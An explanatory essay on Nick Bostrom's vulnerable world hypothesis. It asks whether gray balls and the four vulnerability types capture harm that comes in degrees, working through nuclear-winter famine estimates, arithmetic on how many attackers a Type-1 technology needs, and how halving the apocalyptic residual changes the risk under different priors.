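# Bostrom's vulnerability types and gray balls: do they account for harm that comes in degrees?

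## What is the vulnerable world hypothesis, and why is graded harm a problem for it?

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if people keep inventing new technologies, they will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become much stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, named the hypothesis and wrote its standard statement.

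The discussion site LessWrong, in its entry on the hypothesis, traces an early version of the worry to Bertrand Russell. In 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must destroy itself. Bostrom posted a working paper on the hypothesis in 2018, and the economist Robin Hanson replied to it on 16 November of that year in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The finished article, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019. Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe published a shorter essay for general readers, *How vulnerable is the world?*, in the magazine *Aeon* on 12 February 2021. The essay leaves out one of the article's four types of vulnerability and its numerical threshold for devastation, so the 2019 article is the better text to work from.

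### The urn

Bostrom pictures human creativity as pulling balls out of a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and its color stands for its effect on the people who draw it. White balls are beneficial. FBK Magazine's *For a Human-Centered AI* gives the example of oral rehydration solution, which has saved millions of people from dying of diarrheal disease. Gray balls are, in Bostrom's words, "moderately harmful ones and mixed blessings". Nuclear fission is one, because it led to both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. A black ball is "a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it".

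Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful technology policy. People can take balls out of the urn but cannot put them back, because inventions cannot be un-invented. In the simple version of the picture, they also cannot see a ball's color before drawing it. So if the urn holds a black ball and people keep drawing, somebody will eventually draw it.

The phrase "the civilization that invents it" excludes technologies that destroy only other civilizations. Bostrom allows that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest could count as a black-ball event for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia, but those populations had not invented them. He knows of no human civilization destroyed outright by its own inventions, though some local cultures may have come close. On one account, the people of Easter Island cut down their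 forests and then suffered an environmental collapse.

### The definition

In terms of the urn, the hypothesis is that at least one ball is black. Bostrom states it more exactly as the claim that continued invention will eventually give people abilities that make civilizational devastation "extremely likely", unless civilization has "sufficiently" left the "semi-anarchic default condition".

The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the kind of world order that exists today. It has three features:

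- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Murder is an ordinary example. Well-run states try hard to prevent it, and it still happens.
- Global governance is limited. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states or to protect global commons, least of all where countries see vital security interests at stake. During the Cold War both superpowers feared nuclear annihilation, and decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.
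- Motives are diverse. A large population of people and states acts on a wide range of recognizably human motives. Many of them pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few "the apocalyptic residual". In a large enough population, some people will choose almost any action, however cruel or self-defeating, whether from ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion, an extortion plot or curiosity. Bostrom finds it plausible that no threat of punishment would deter more than one person in a million. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that policy could shrink this fraction, because people enter the residual for reasons, and totalitarian regimes and ideologies are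 an important one.

"Devastation" is a weaker word than "destroys", which appears in the description of a black ball. Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. He sets the threshold well short of human extinction because he wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies. He does not put a number on "extremely likely".

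The "unless" clause makes the hypothesis conditional. A world could have a black ball in its urn and survive if it had moved far enough out of the semi-anarchic condition before the ball did its damage. Bostrom thinks a general ability to survive black balls would require policing that could stop almost any individual from carrying out a destructive act, and global governance that could hold states to agreements they would rather break. He acknowledges that both carry serious dangers, including despotism, and does not judge whether they would be desirable overall.

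Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as "an open question", but adds that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He mainly claims that the hypothesis is useful because it helps bring out considerations about humanity's situation. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, approves of this approach because a question can have value before anyone knows the answer. He adds that the hypothesis is hard to settle because it covers all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore. Even if a cheap invention wiped everyone out, that would not prove that the outcome had been close to inevitable.

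### Four ways to be vulnerable

A black ball does not have to be a weapon that anyone can use. Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability and labels each with an imagined scenario.

- Type-1, "easy nukes": a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely, as it might if anyone could build an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
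- Type-2a, "safe first strike": a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and face incentives to do so.
- Type-2b, "worse global warming": very many actors face incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastation.
- Type-0, "surprising strangelets": a technology carries a hidden risk, so that its discovery by default leads to devastation by accident, as when a physics experiment unexpectedly starts converting the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

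### The objection from graded harm

A technology may kill nobody, a hundred people, or a hundred million. The chance of harm can be one in a million or nine in ten, and the damage can last a month or a century. None of these scales has a natural cutoff between gray and black. Yet the hypothesis classifies every ball as either black or not, so whether the urn contains a black ball is also a yes-or-no question.

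Stated this way, the objection is only that "black" has an arbitrary boundary. Bostrom could dismiss it, since many useful categories have arbitrary boundaries. Doctors, for example, define a fever as starting at 38 degrees, although body temperature varies continuously.

The more serious complaint is that a yes-or-no verdict discards information about how much harm to expect. Suppose two worlds each have eight billion people and remain in the semi-anarchic default condition. The first is certain to invent a technology that kills 14 per cent of its population, and the second is certain to invent one that has a 90 per cent chance of killing 15 per cent and otherwise kills nobody. Assume that 90 per cent counts as "extremely likely", that neither world faces any other serious danger, and that neither economy shrinks by half for a decade. The expected number of deaths is then 1.12 billion in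 the first world (0.14 × 8 billion) and 1.08 billion in the second (0.9 × 0.15 × 8 billion). Yet the hypothesis is true only of the second world, so the verdict is more reassuring for the world with more expected deaths.

A technology that kills a thousand people and one that kills a billion also get the same classification, because both fall below the threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population. For someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, the difference between those two matters far more than the difference between 14 and 15 per cent.

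The threshold matters because Bostrom argues that the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is "roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world ...". A technology that kills 14 per cent of humanity does nothing by itself to make the hypothesis true, so it adds nothing to this reason. Bostrom does list the prevention of wars that do not threaten civilizational devastation among the side benefits of global governance. But he weighs such benefits separately, and the hypothesis itself counts only harms that reach the threshold.

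Nielsen comes closest to making this objection. As a rough opposite to Bostrom's hypothesis, Nielsen proposes a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable. Nielsen then says in passing that the choice between a friendly and a vulnerable world is "actually a continuum", but keeps using the two-way split because many positions on how to govern technology take one side or the other. The continuum also lies between two claims about how likely catastrophe is, which leaves open what to do about catastrophes of different sizes. Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022) already gives a graded reading of the urn, describing the balls as technologies "of varying degrees of danger and reward", but offers it as a summary of Bostrom, not as a criticism.

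Among other critics, Ćirković thinks the urn is a poor model of real invention because it makes discovery look like a random draw, when people could map the space of possible technologies and find the dangerous regions in advance. Hanson worries that policy reasoning goes wrong when it starts from very unlikely but extreme scenarios, and points out that other extreme scenarios may count against more governance. His concern is related, since a theory built around the worst outcomes can easily lead to such reasoning, but it is not about harm coming in degrees. The argument from the two worlds is therefore best treated as a possible objection to Bostrom and not credited to any of these critics.

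Bostrom knows the metaphor is crude and amends it partway through the article. The balls might have textures that give some clue to their color, or elastic bands might join some of them, so that drawing one drags others along. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors all reaching in at once. These changes affect what people can know about a ball before they draw it and the order in which balls come out, but they don't change the colors.

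Bostrom does allow for degrees in parts of his hypothesis. A note to the article calls anarchy "a matter of degree", and the word "sufficiently" in the definition allows for worlds that have only partly left the semi-anarchic condition. But he treats devastation as something a world either faces or does not.

Two other parts of the article, gray balls and the four vulnerability types, look more promising as a reply. Gray balls allow for technologies that are moderately harmful without being black balls. The four types describe how harm that is small in each instance, or that may never happen, can still amount to a civilizational threat, as with hundreds of separate attacks under Type-1 or billions of slightly damaging choices under Type-2b. Together they might cover harm of every size. But all four types are defined by an outcome of "civilizational devastation", and gray balls are harmful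 technologies that fall short of it.

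## What makes a technology a gray ball?

Bostrom defines "black ball" and "civilizational devastation" but not "gray ball." The word "gray" occurs only three times in the 2019 article, so readers have to infer its meaning from those passages.

Bostrom first mentions gray balls when he describes the urn, explaining "various shades of gray" as moderately harmful technologies and mixed blessings. He returns to them after the "easy nukes" story. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to produce, so he concludes, "We pulled out a gray ball that time." In a list of countermeasures, he also notes in passing that restricting access to materials, instruments and infrastructure works well against some "(gray-ball) threats" but fails when the ingredients are already everywhere.

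In the urn passage, "gray" describes a technology's effects on people. In the nuclear passage, Bostrom uses the label because bombs are hard to make, and in his list of countermeasures, gray threats are those that ordinary controls can handle. He does not consistently separate gray balls from black ones in this last way, because his policy summary also recommends background checks, licensing and closely monitored DNA synthesis as partial protection against some black balls.

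### Moderate harm, mixed blessings and uncertain effects

"Moderately harmful" and "mixed blessing" are separate ideas. A new nerve agent might kill thousands of people and benefit nobody, which would make it moderately harmful but not a mixed blessing. A mixed blessing has to bring benefits, but it can do any amount of harm. If a technology cured every disease for thirty years and then, by default, destroyed civilization, many people would call it a mixed blessing, though a very bad one. It would be a black ball by Bostrom's definition, which depends only on whether a technology destroys its inventors, regardless of any earlier benefits. A mixed blessing is therefore a gray ball only if it doesn't meet the definition of a black ball.

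Nothing in Bostrom's description suggests that gray balls are technologies with uncertain effects, although a gray area in ordinary English is a matter on which nobody is sure. In the simple version of the urn, nobody can tell the color of any ball before drawing it, so uncertainty doesn't distinguish the gray ones. Reading gray as uncertain also fits badly with his example of nuclear fission, which he called gray some eighty years after its discovery, when people had long since seen what it could do.

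Bostrom introduces partial knowledge only when he gives the balls textures. He wants to recommend differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. That advice makes no sense if every color is a complete surprise, so he supposes that texture correlates with color and that people can feel a ball before they pull it out. If ten balls have the same rough surface, and nine are white and one is black, anyone who touches one of them should worry, since it has a one in ten chance of being black. But none of the ten is gray, because the texture is only evidence of a ball's color and doesn't change it.

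### Fission and the 15 per cent line

Fission is the only technology that Bostrom names as a gray ball, so it is the best test of what he means. It is clearly a mixed blessing, but it is harder to say whether its harm is moderate. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities in war, killing far less than 15 per cent of humanity, but today's weapons could do much more harm.

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 of those were on missiles and aircraft.

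In a 2022 *Nature Food* paper, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how many people a nuclear war would kill and found that most would die of hunger. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, spread around the globe, block sunlight and disrupt the climate for about a decade. The team modeled climate, crops and fisheries for six amounts of soot, then calculated how many people each country could feed.

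| Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of the model's population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
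| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |

The first five rows show wars between India and Pakistan, and the last shows a war among the major powers. The hunger figures are for a case in which international food trade stops, people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and each country keeps as many people as possible alive on a minimum ration. The model uses the 2010 population of the countries it covers, 6.7 billion. Live Science's *'Nuclear winter' from a US-Russia conflict would wipe out 63%* gives a lower percentage for the largest war because it divides five billion deaths by the 2022 world population.

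The war with 250 bombs of 15 kilotons stays below Bostrom's severity threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. Even counting all the direct deaths as well as the hunger deaths, the total is 978 million, or 14.6 per cent of the model's population. The war would cross the threshold if each of the 250 bombs yielded 50 kilotons, so the threshold falls between two wars that involve the same countries and the same number of weapons. SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) lists 190 warheads for India and 170 for Pakistan, enough in number for either of these wars but not for the one with 500 weapons.

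Even in the largest war, direct deaths are 360 million, or 4.5 per cent of eight billion people, which is far below the threshold for devastation. Whether a nuclear war would count as devastation by its death toll therefore depends mostly on the size of the famine, which is disputed.

Part of the dispute is about how much soot fires would produce and spread. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, Reisner and colleagues expect less soot than Xia's team does, with less severe results. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, another review, recommends that researchers try to reproduce the climate simulations with other models. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds relatively large uncertainties in how cities would burn, how much smoke they would emit, and how ecosystems, economies and people would respond.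 The severe scenarios have not been ruled out, though. According to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), some simulations with large amounts of soot produce more cooling than the last ice age did. A United Nations scientific panel will report on these questions in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

How many people starve also depends on what the survivors do. Xia and colleagues calculate that even after the war with 500 weapons, there would be enough food for everyone if people shared it evenly across the world, wasted none at home and ate all the crops now fed to livestock. The same soot could starve 2.5 billion people or, in principle, nobody. Sharing on that scale would be very hard to organize after a nuclear war, so zero is better read as a lower limit than as a forecast.

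Despite these doubts, it would be strange to call the harm that fission makes possible moderate. Bostrom says that the arsenals of 1986, with 70,000 warheads, were "more than enough to devastate civilization". If he still calls fission gray, his reason must be that devastation was not extremely likely. Fissile material is hard to make, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no other group has ever had one. Nielsen calculates that the energy released by a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, while the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money. If someone found an easier way to release that energy in an explosion, little else would keep the price high.

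People also disagree about how unlikely devastation was. Bostrom cites an estimate by Carl Lundgren that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. The scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the probability was always very low. An article on emergency foods, *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, cites two models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one such war would be 63 per cent over a century and 90 per cent over 230 years. Depending on the probability threshold, fission could then count as gray over a few decades but black over a few centuries.

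### Can a ball change color?

Bostrom says vulnerabilities can open and close. In the "easy nukes" story, the vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the easy method. It closes when people can, at a reasonable cost, stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when they lose the ability to make the bombs. Losing that ability may not be enough, because finished bombs could outlast the factories that made them. A world with an open vulnerability can still be "stabilized" if it leaves the semi-anarchic default condition in a way that prevents the catastrophe.

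Bostrom seems to treat the color of a ball as fixed. He describes technologies that only specialists could use for the first several years, until ordinary people could master them, and he calls these technologies black from the start.

That makes it hard to say how fission should be classified if bombs became easy to build. Bostrom wants to discourage research on laser isotope separation, a way to enrich uranium, because cheaper or more compact enrichment would weaken an important barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Suppose such research made bombs as easy to build as in his story. One could describe the same danger by saying that fission had turned from gray to black, or that fission was still gray and the new enrichment method was the black ball.

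Maxwell Tabarrok, in the 2022 essay on Enlightenment values, argues that colors do change, because the risk from one technology depends on which others people already have. If people had drawn protection against nuclear explosions from the urn before easy nukes, the easy-nukes ball would no longer have been black when they drew it. Tabarrok calls such protective inventions antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetically improved immune systems could be antidotes to bioterrorism. Explosion-resistant buildings or vehicles that let people live farther apart could be antidotes to easy nukes.

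Tabarrok thinks that every black ball almost certainly has an antidote, so he concludes that many people should draw from the urn at once, because a danger and its antidote may then come out together. Drawing at once helps less than it might seem to. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one danger and one antidote, and people empty it in random batches of equal size. If they draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes out before the danger half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two balls share a batch with probability 9/99, so the antidote comes out no later than the danger about 55 per cent of the time. With batches of fifty, this rises to about 75 per cent.

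Even if a vaccine arrives at the same time as a weapon, it may not be enough, since the weapon may need only one user while the vaccine has to reach billions of people. Tabarrok accepts that relative cost matters, and suggests that a virus costing $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose. Bostrom also doubts that an antidote always exists. He thinks there may be no technology that protects against nuclear weapons, in which case discovering an easy way to make them could leave the world permanently vulnerable.

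Nielsen argues that destructive power depends on the whole set of technologies in use and on the environment, not just on whether a specific antidote exists. Fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building codes. Whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains thinly coated with magnesium oxide. Ordinary fires cannot burn there, so its inhabitants would barely know what fire was. But a little oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the sand, and burning magnesium is hot enough to pull more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide. The fire could then spread across the surface and consume everything in its path. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example still shows how fire, which is at worst a gray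 ball on Earth, could be a black ball on a different planet.

A ball's color also depends on whose losses count. Bostrom allows that European seafaring could count as a black-ball event for some indigenous peoples, but it brought Europeans trade and conquest, so it was not a black ball for them. He says something similar about the Neanderthals and Denisovans, whose extinction the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped along. Today, a technology that wiped out a country of 80 million people would kill 1 per cent of humanity. It would be a black ball for that country, but its death toll would be far below the threshold for civilizational devastation.

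### Does gray measure anything?

Bostrom gives no way to place a technology on the scale that the phrase "shades of gray" suggests, which runs from slightly harmful to almost black. Different ways of measuring harm produce different orders. Nielsen mentions asbestos as an application that a society might ban without restricting the science behind it. Asbestos cannot devastate civilization, but it has harmed people steadily for decades. Fission is far darker than asbestos if the shade measures the worst possible outcome, but asbestos could well be darker if it measures deaths so far.

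Expected harm is another possible measure of how gray a ball is. A 1 per cent annual chance of a war that kills 5.3 billion people comes to 53 million expected deaths a year, which would put fission very close to black. Both the probability and the death toll are disputed, and Bostrom doesn't propose this measure or any other.

A gray ball is therefore best understood as any ball that is neither white nor black. Some gray balls cause harm of any size short of devastation, including the slow damage from CFCs and fossil fuels. Others could cause devastation but are not "extremely likely" to, so two gray balls may have very little in common.

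Gray balls also have no part in the hypothesis, which, in terms of the urn, is only that at least one ball is black. Painting every gray ball white would not change whether the hypothesis is true. The urn thus has room for moderate harm, but such harm could matter to the hypothesis only if a gray ball later turned black or if several gray balls together did harm that none could do alone.

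## How does Type-1 weigh ease of use against the harm of each attack?

A technology can be a black ball even if each use does only moderate harm. Bostrom counts all the attacks that a technology makes possible when diagnosing a Type-1 vulnerability, because weapons that can each destroy only one city can still devastate civilization if enough people use them.

### Easy nukes and its variants

In the "easy nukes" story, the physicist Leo Szilard, who really did think of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that anyone can start one with glass, metal and a battery. He tries to keep this secret, but other physicists are bound to discover it too. Even if the US government bans nuclear physics, former physics students will wonder why, and some will work it out. Governments then try to confiscate glass and batteries, which are everywhere. Nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious destroy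 many cities. The survivors abandon the remaining cities and live under constant surveillance. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

Nielsen has a name for inventions of this kind, "recipes for ruin", meaning recipes that are simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and almost impossible to govern. Type-1 is a wider category, because a technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is destructive enough. Bostrom shows this with three variants of the story:

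- "Very easy nukes": anybody can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. This is definitely a vulnerability.
- "Moderately easy nukes": five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. This "might not quite rise" to a vulnerability, because the great majority of cities might survive, although a well-resourced terrorist group would become much more dangerous.
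- "Moderately easy bio-doom": the same team needs the same year, but a single release of what they make can kill billions. This is a vulnerability, and civilization would probably last only a few years.

The second and third variants are equally easy, so their verdicts differ only because of the harm that a single attack does. Bostrom concludes that a Type-1 vulnerability exists if it is either extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm. By "moderate harm" he means something like the loss of a city.

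### Why separate attacks add up

Even if hydrogen bombs were easy to make, one person would struggle to build hundreds and take them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But hundreds of people might each destroy one city, and Bostrom points out in a note that they would not need to coordinate. The police therefore could not end the danger by breaking up a single conspiracy.

He says this "almost follows from the law of large numbers". Suppose each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to carry out such an attack. Among 8.3 billion people, the expected number who want to is 8,300, and the actual number would almost always fall between 8,000 and 8,600, even though nobody can tell in advance who they will be.

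Real attackers would not be independent, though. Bostrom expects the first attack to give other people the idea, which would raise the number of attacks. Attacks would also lead governments to search homes and people to leave cities, which would lower the number of attacks or the harm each one did.

### The arithmetic

Bostrom gives no formula for weighing ease against destructiveness, but a simple one fits his examples:

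expected deaths = people able to attack × share of them willing × deaths per attack

The technology reaches the severity threshold if the result is at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or 1.245 billion of 8.3 billion people.

If everyone is able to attack and one person in a million is willing, there will be 8,300 attacks, and each has to kill 150,000 people for the total to reach 15 per cent of the population. The 150,000 doesn't depend on the size of the population, since it is 15 per cent divided by one in a million. If only a million people are able, the expected number of attackers is one, and that person has to kill 1.245 billion people. Between these extremes, every tenfold fall in the number of people able to attack requires a tenfold rise in deaths per attack.

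For comparison, *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analyzes a database of terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2006. The deadliest was the attack on New York City on 11 September 2001, listed with 2,749 deaths. An attack that kills 150,000 people would be about 55 times as deadly, and the calculation assumes 8,300 such attacks.

Type-1 requires devastation to be "extremely likely", so reaching the threshold for devastation on average is also not enough. If one attack is enough to cause devastation and the expected number of attackers is one, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody attacks. The table uses 95 per cent as a stand-in for "extremely likely" and assumes that each person able to attack independently has a one in a million chance of doing so.

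| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed to reach the line | People able, if expected deaths just reach the line | People able, for a 95 per cent chance of reaching it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.245 billion | 1 | 1 million | 3 million |
| 124.5 million | 10 | 10 million | 15.7 million |
| 12.45 million | 100 | 100 million | 117 million |
| 1.245 million | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1.05 billion |
| 150,000 | 8,300 | 8.3 billion | 8.45 billion |

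In the first row, the number of people able to attack has to triple before devastation is 95 per cent likely. In the last row, a 2 per cent increase would be enough, although the total would exceed the world's population. The trade-off between ease and destructiveness is therefore not quite one for one. A technology that depends on one enormous attack needs a larger margin than one that depends on thousands of smaller attacks, because the number of attackers is less predictable when it is small.

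The formula also helps explain why Bostrom hesitates over "moderately easy nukes". If all 8,300 willing people found one another and formed teams of five, each of the 1,660 teams would have to kill 750,000 people to reach the line of 1.245 billion deaths. In the smallest of the nuclear wars that Lili Xia and colleagues modeled, each bomb directly killed about 270,000. At that rate 1,660 bombs would kill 448 million people, well short of the line, and bombs of only a few kilotons would presumably kill fewer. But if every team escaped arrest and made another bomb each year, the total would pass the line in the third year. In "moderately easy bio-doom", one successful team would be enough.

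That calculation overestimates the attackers' chances, since most people with apocalyptic motives would never meet four others they could trust. Ćirković thinks even Type-1 vulnerabilities are likely to have a logistic threshold, meaning a minimum number of people who must work together. If so, the number of willing individuals matters less than the number of teams they can form.

### What the formula leaves out

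The formula assumes that every willing person attacks exactly once, that every attack succeeds and that the deaths add up. This is too pessimistic because police would stop some attacks, but it could also be too optimistic because harm can grow faster than the number of attacks. In the Xia team's model, a war with 250 bombs used 2.5 times as many as a war with 100 bombs of the same size, but left 3.6 times as many people without food. Attacks on cities could also halve world GDP for a decade, and so meet Bostrom's economic criterion, long before they killed 15 per cent of humanity.

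The formula also has no time limit. Bostrom defines devastation as a destructive "event" but doesn't explain how close together thousands of separate attacks must be to count as one event. Surely 8,300 attacks within a year would count, but it is less clear that the same number spread over two centuries would.

The share of people willing to attack is the least certain input. Bostrom cites no measurement for his figure of more than one person in a million, and the share must depend on what the technology does. He compares nuclear attackers with malicious hackers, who have similar motives, and says far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would disable a city's computers. The inputs are therefore not independent. A technology that kills more people per attack may attract fewer attackers, so an increase in destructiveness may raise expected deaths by less than the formula implies. Given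 these problems, the formula's results are best read as orders of magnitude.

The formula also shows what to measure to tell whether the world is approaching a Type-1 vulnerability. Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubted that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, who had looked at the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

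This is good evidence against a gradual move toward "easy nukes", but much weaker evidence against Bostrom's main worry, a discovery that "suddenly democratizes mass destruction", because in his story the trend would have looked flat until Szilard had his idea.

### Halving the apocalyptic residual

If half as many people are willing to attack, the formula gives half as many expected deaths. Yet Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Both can be true because he is estimating the probability of devastation, and half as many attackers would often still be more than enough to cause it.

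He does not show the calculation. Let R be the number of people in the residual and M the number of attackers a new technology would require for devastation. Civilization is devastated if M is no greater than R, so halving the residual prevents devastation only if M is between R/2 and R. If M is smaller, the remaining attackers are still enough.

Nobody knows what M will be for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Bostrom suggests a roughly uniform prior in log space, also called a log-uniform prior. This means giving the same probability to each tenfold range, so that M is as likely to be between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. Every doubling then has the same probability too. A tenfold range has a width of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and a doubling has a width of log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. If M could lie anywhere in the k orders of magnitude below R, the chance that it falls in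 the top doubling is

log₁₀(2) / k

This is 10 per cent if k is 3 and 5 per cent if k is 6, which matches Bostrom's figures.

In an essay for Bostrom's institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt used the same log-uniform prior for research problems when nobody knows even roughly how hard they are. He assumed that solving a problem takes an unknown amount of effort, and that each doubling of effort has the same chance of reaching that threshold. Cotton-Barratt recommends the prior as a crude approximation that is easy to work with. It cannot hold over an unlimited range, because the probabilities would not add up to one, and it can fail where something is known about the upper or lower bound.

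An attack needs at least one attacker, which sets the lower bound for Type-1. If the residual has 8,300 members, only 3.9 orders of magnitude separate one attacker from all of them, and halving the residual saves 7.7 per cent. Enlarging the residual would bring the saving down to 5 per cent only once it had a million members, or about one person in every 8,300. Ćirković's logistic threshold would increase the saving. If devastation always took at least 100 attackers, only 1.9 orders of magnitude would remain, and the saving would be 16 per cent.

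Bostrom's own illustration fits his estimate less well. He imagines a technology that makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, and treats death tolls of one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive as roughly equally likely. If everybody is able and one in a million is willing, halving the residual leaves 4,150 attackers. Even in the mildest case they could kill 4.15 billion people, more than three times the threshold. The saving would be zero, because halving the residual would not prevent devastation in any of the five cases. If only one person in ten million is willing, and an attack could kill any number of people from a million to everyone, the saving would be 8 per cent. Bostrom's estimate therefore needs either a smaller residual than he finds plausible or a technology that many people cannot use.

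### Other priors

The estimate also depends on the shape of the prior, meaning how much rarer the more destructive technologies are. If half as many people attack, each one has to kill twice as many to reach the threshold. Records of past disasters are a source of some alternatives to Bostrom's assumption.

Clauset and colleagues found that deaths in the larger terrorist attacks follow a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−1.38). Doubling x multiplies that chance by 2^(−1.38), or about 0.38. If the destructiveness of new technologies followed the same law, halving the residual would reduce the probability of devastation by about 62 per cent. Clauset and colleagues also report that earlier studies of wars found a power law with an equivalent exponent of about 1, which would reduce the probability by about half.

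Epidemics have a much heavier tail, so very large ones are less rare relative to small ones. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) analyzed 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. Two distributions fit the larger ones: a power law with an exponent of about 0.34, and a log-normal, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. Corral could not tell which was right.

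| Prior for the deaths per attack | Reduction in the probability of devastation if the residual halves |
| --- | --- |
| Log-uniform, six orders of magnitude | 5% |
| Log-uniform, three orders of magnitude | 10% |
| Log-normal, as for epidemics | 20% |
| Power law, as for epidemics | 21% |
| Power law, as for wars | 50% |
| Power law, as for terrorist attacks | 62% |

The reduction depends on how many people each attack has to kill if the distribution is log-normal, but not if the tail follows a power law. The 20 per cent in the table assumes that everyone is able to attack and that each attack has to kill 150,000 people. If there were only 100 attackers, each would have to kill about 12 million, and halving their number would reduce the probability by 34 per cent.

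None of these distributions describes what a future invention will make possible. The terrorism data reflect the weapons people had between 1968 and 2006, and almost all the attacks were tiny compared with those in Bostrom's examples. The epidemic data are also incomplete. Corral notes that the list has only one event between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, which surely means many others are missing. Bostrom could reply that he is asking only about technologies that have already turned out to be black balls, and that past disasters are a poor guide to those.

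That is a fair reply, but his figure of 5 to 10 per cent still depends on the choice of prior. His weaker claim, that halving the residual reduces the risk by much less than half, is more robust. It holds for the log-uniform prior and both epidemic priors, but fails for the two priors in which large harms quickly become rare.

### When one attack is enough

John Sotos assumes that any single use of the technology ends civilization, so he doesn't need to ask how many attacks it would take. He posted the model in 2017 and published it as *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). It generalizes Cooper's argument in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) that every civilization advanced enough for space travel destroys itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Both papers offer this kind of self-destruction as a solution to the Fermi paradox,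 the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of intelligent life elsewhere if such life is common.

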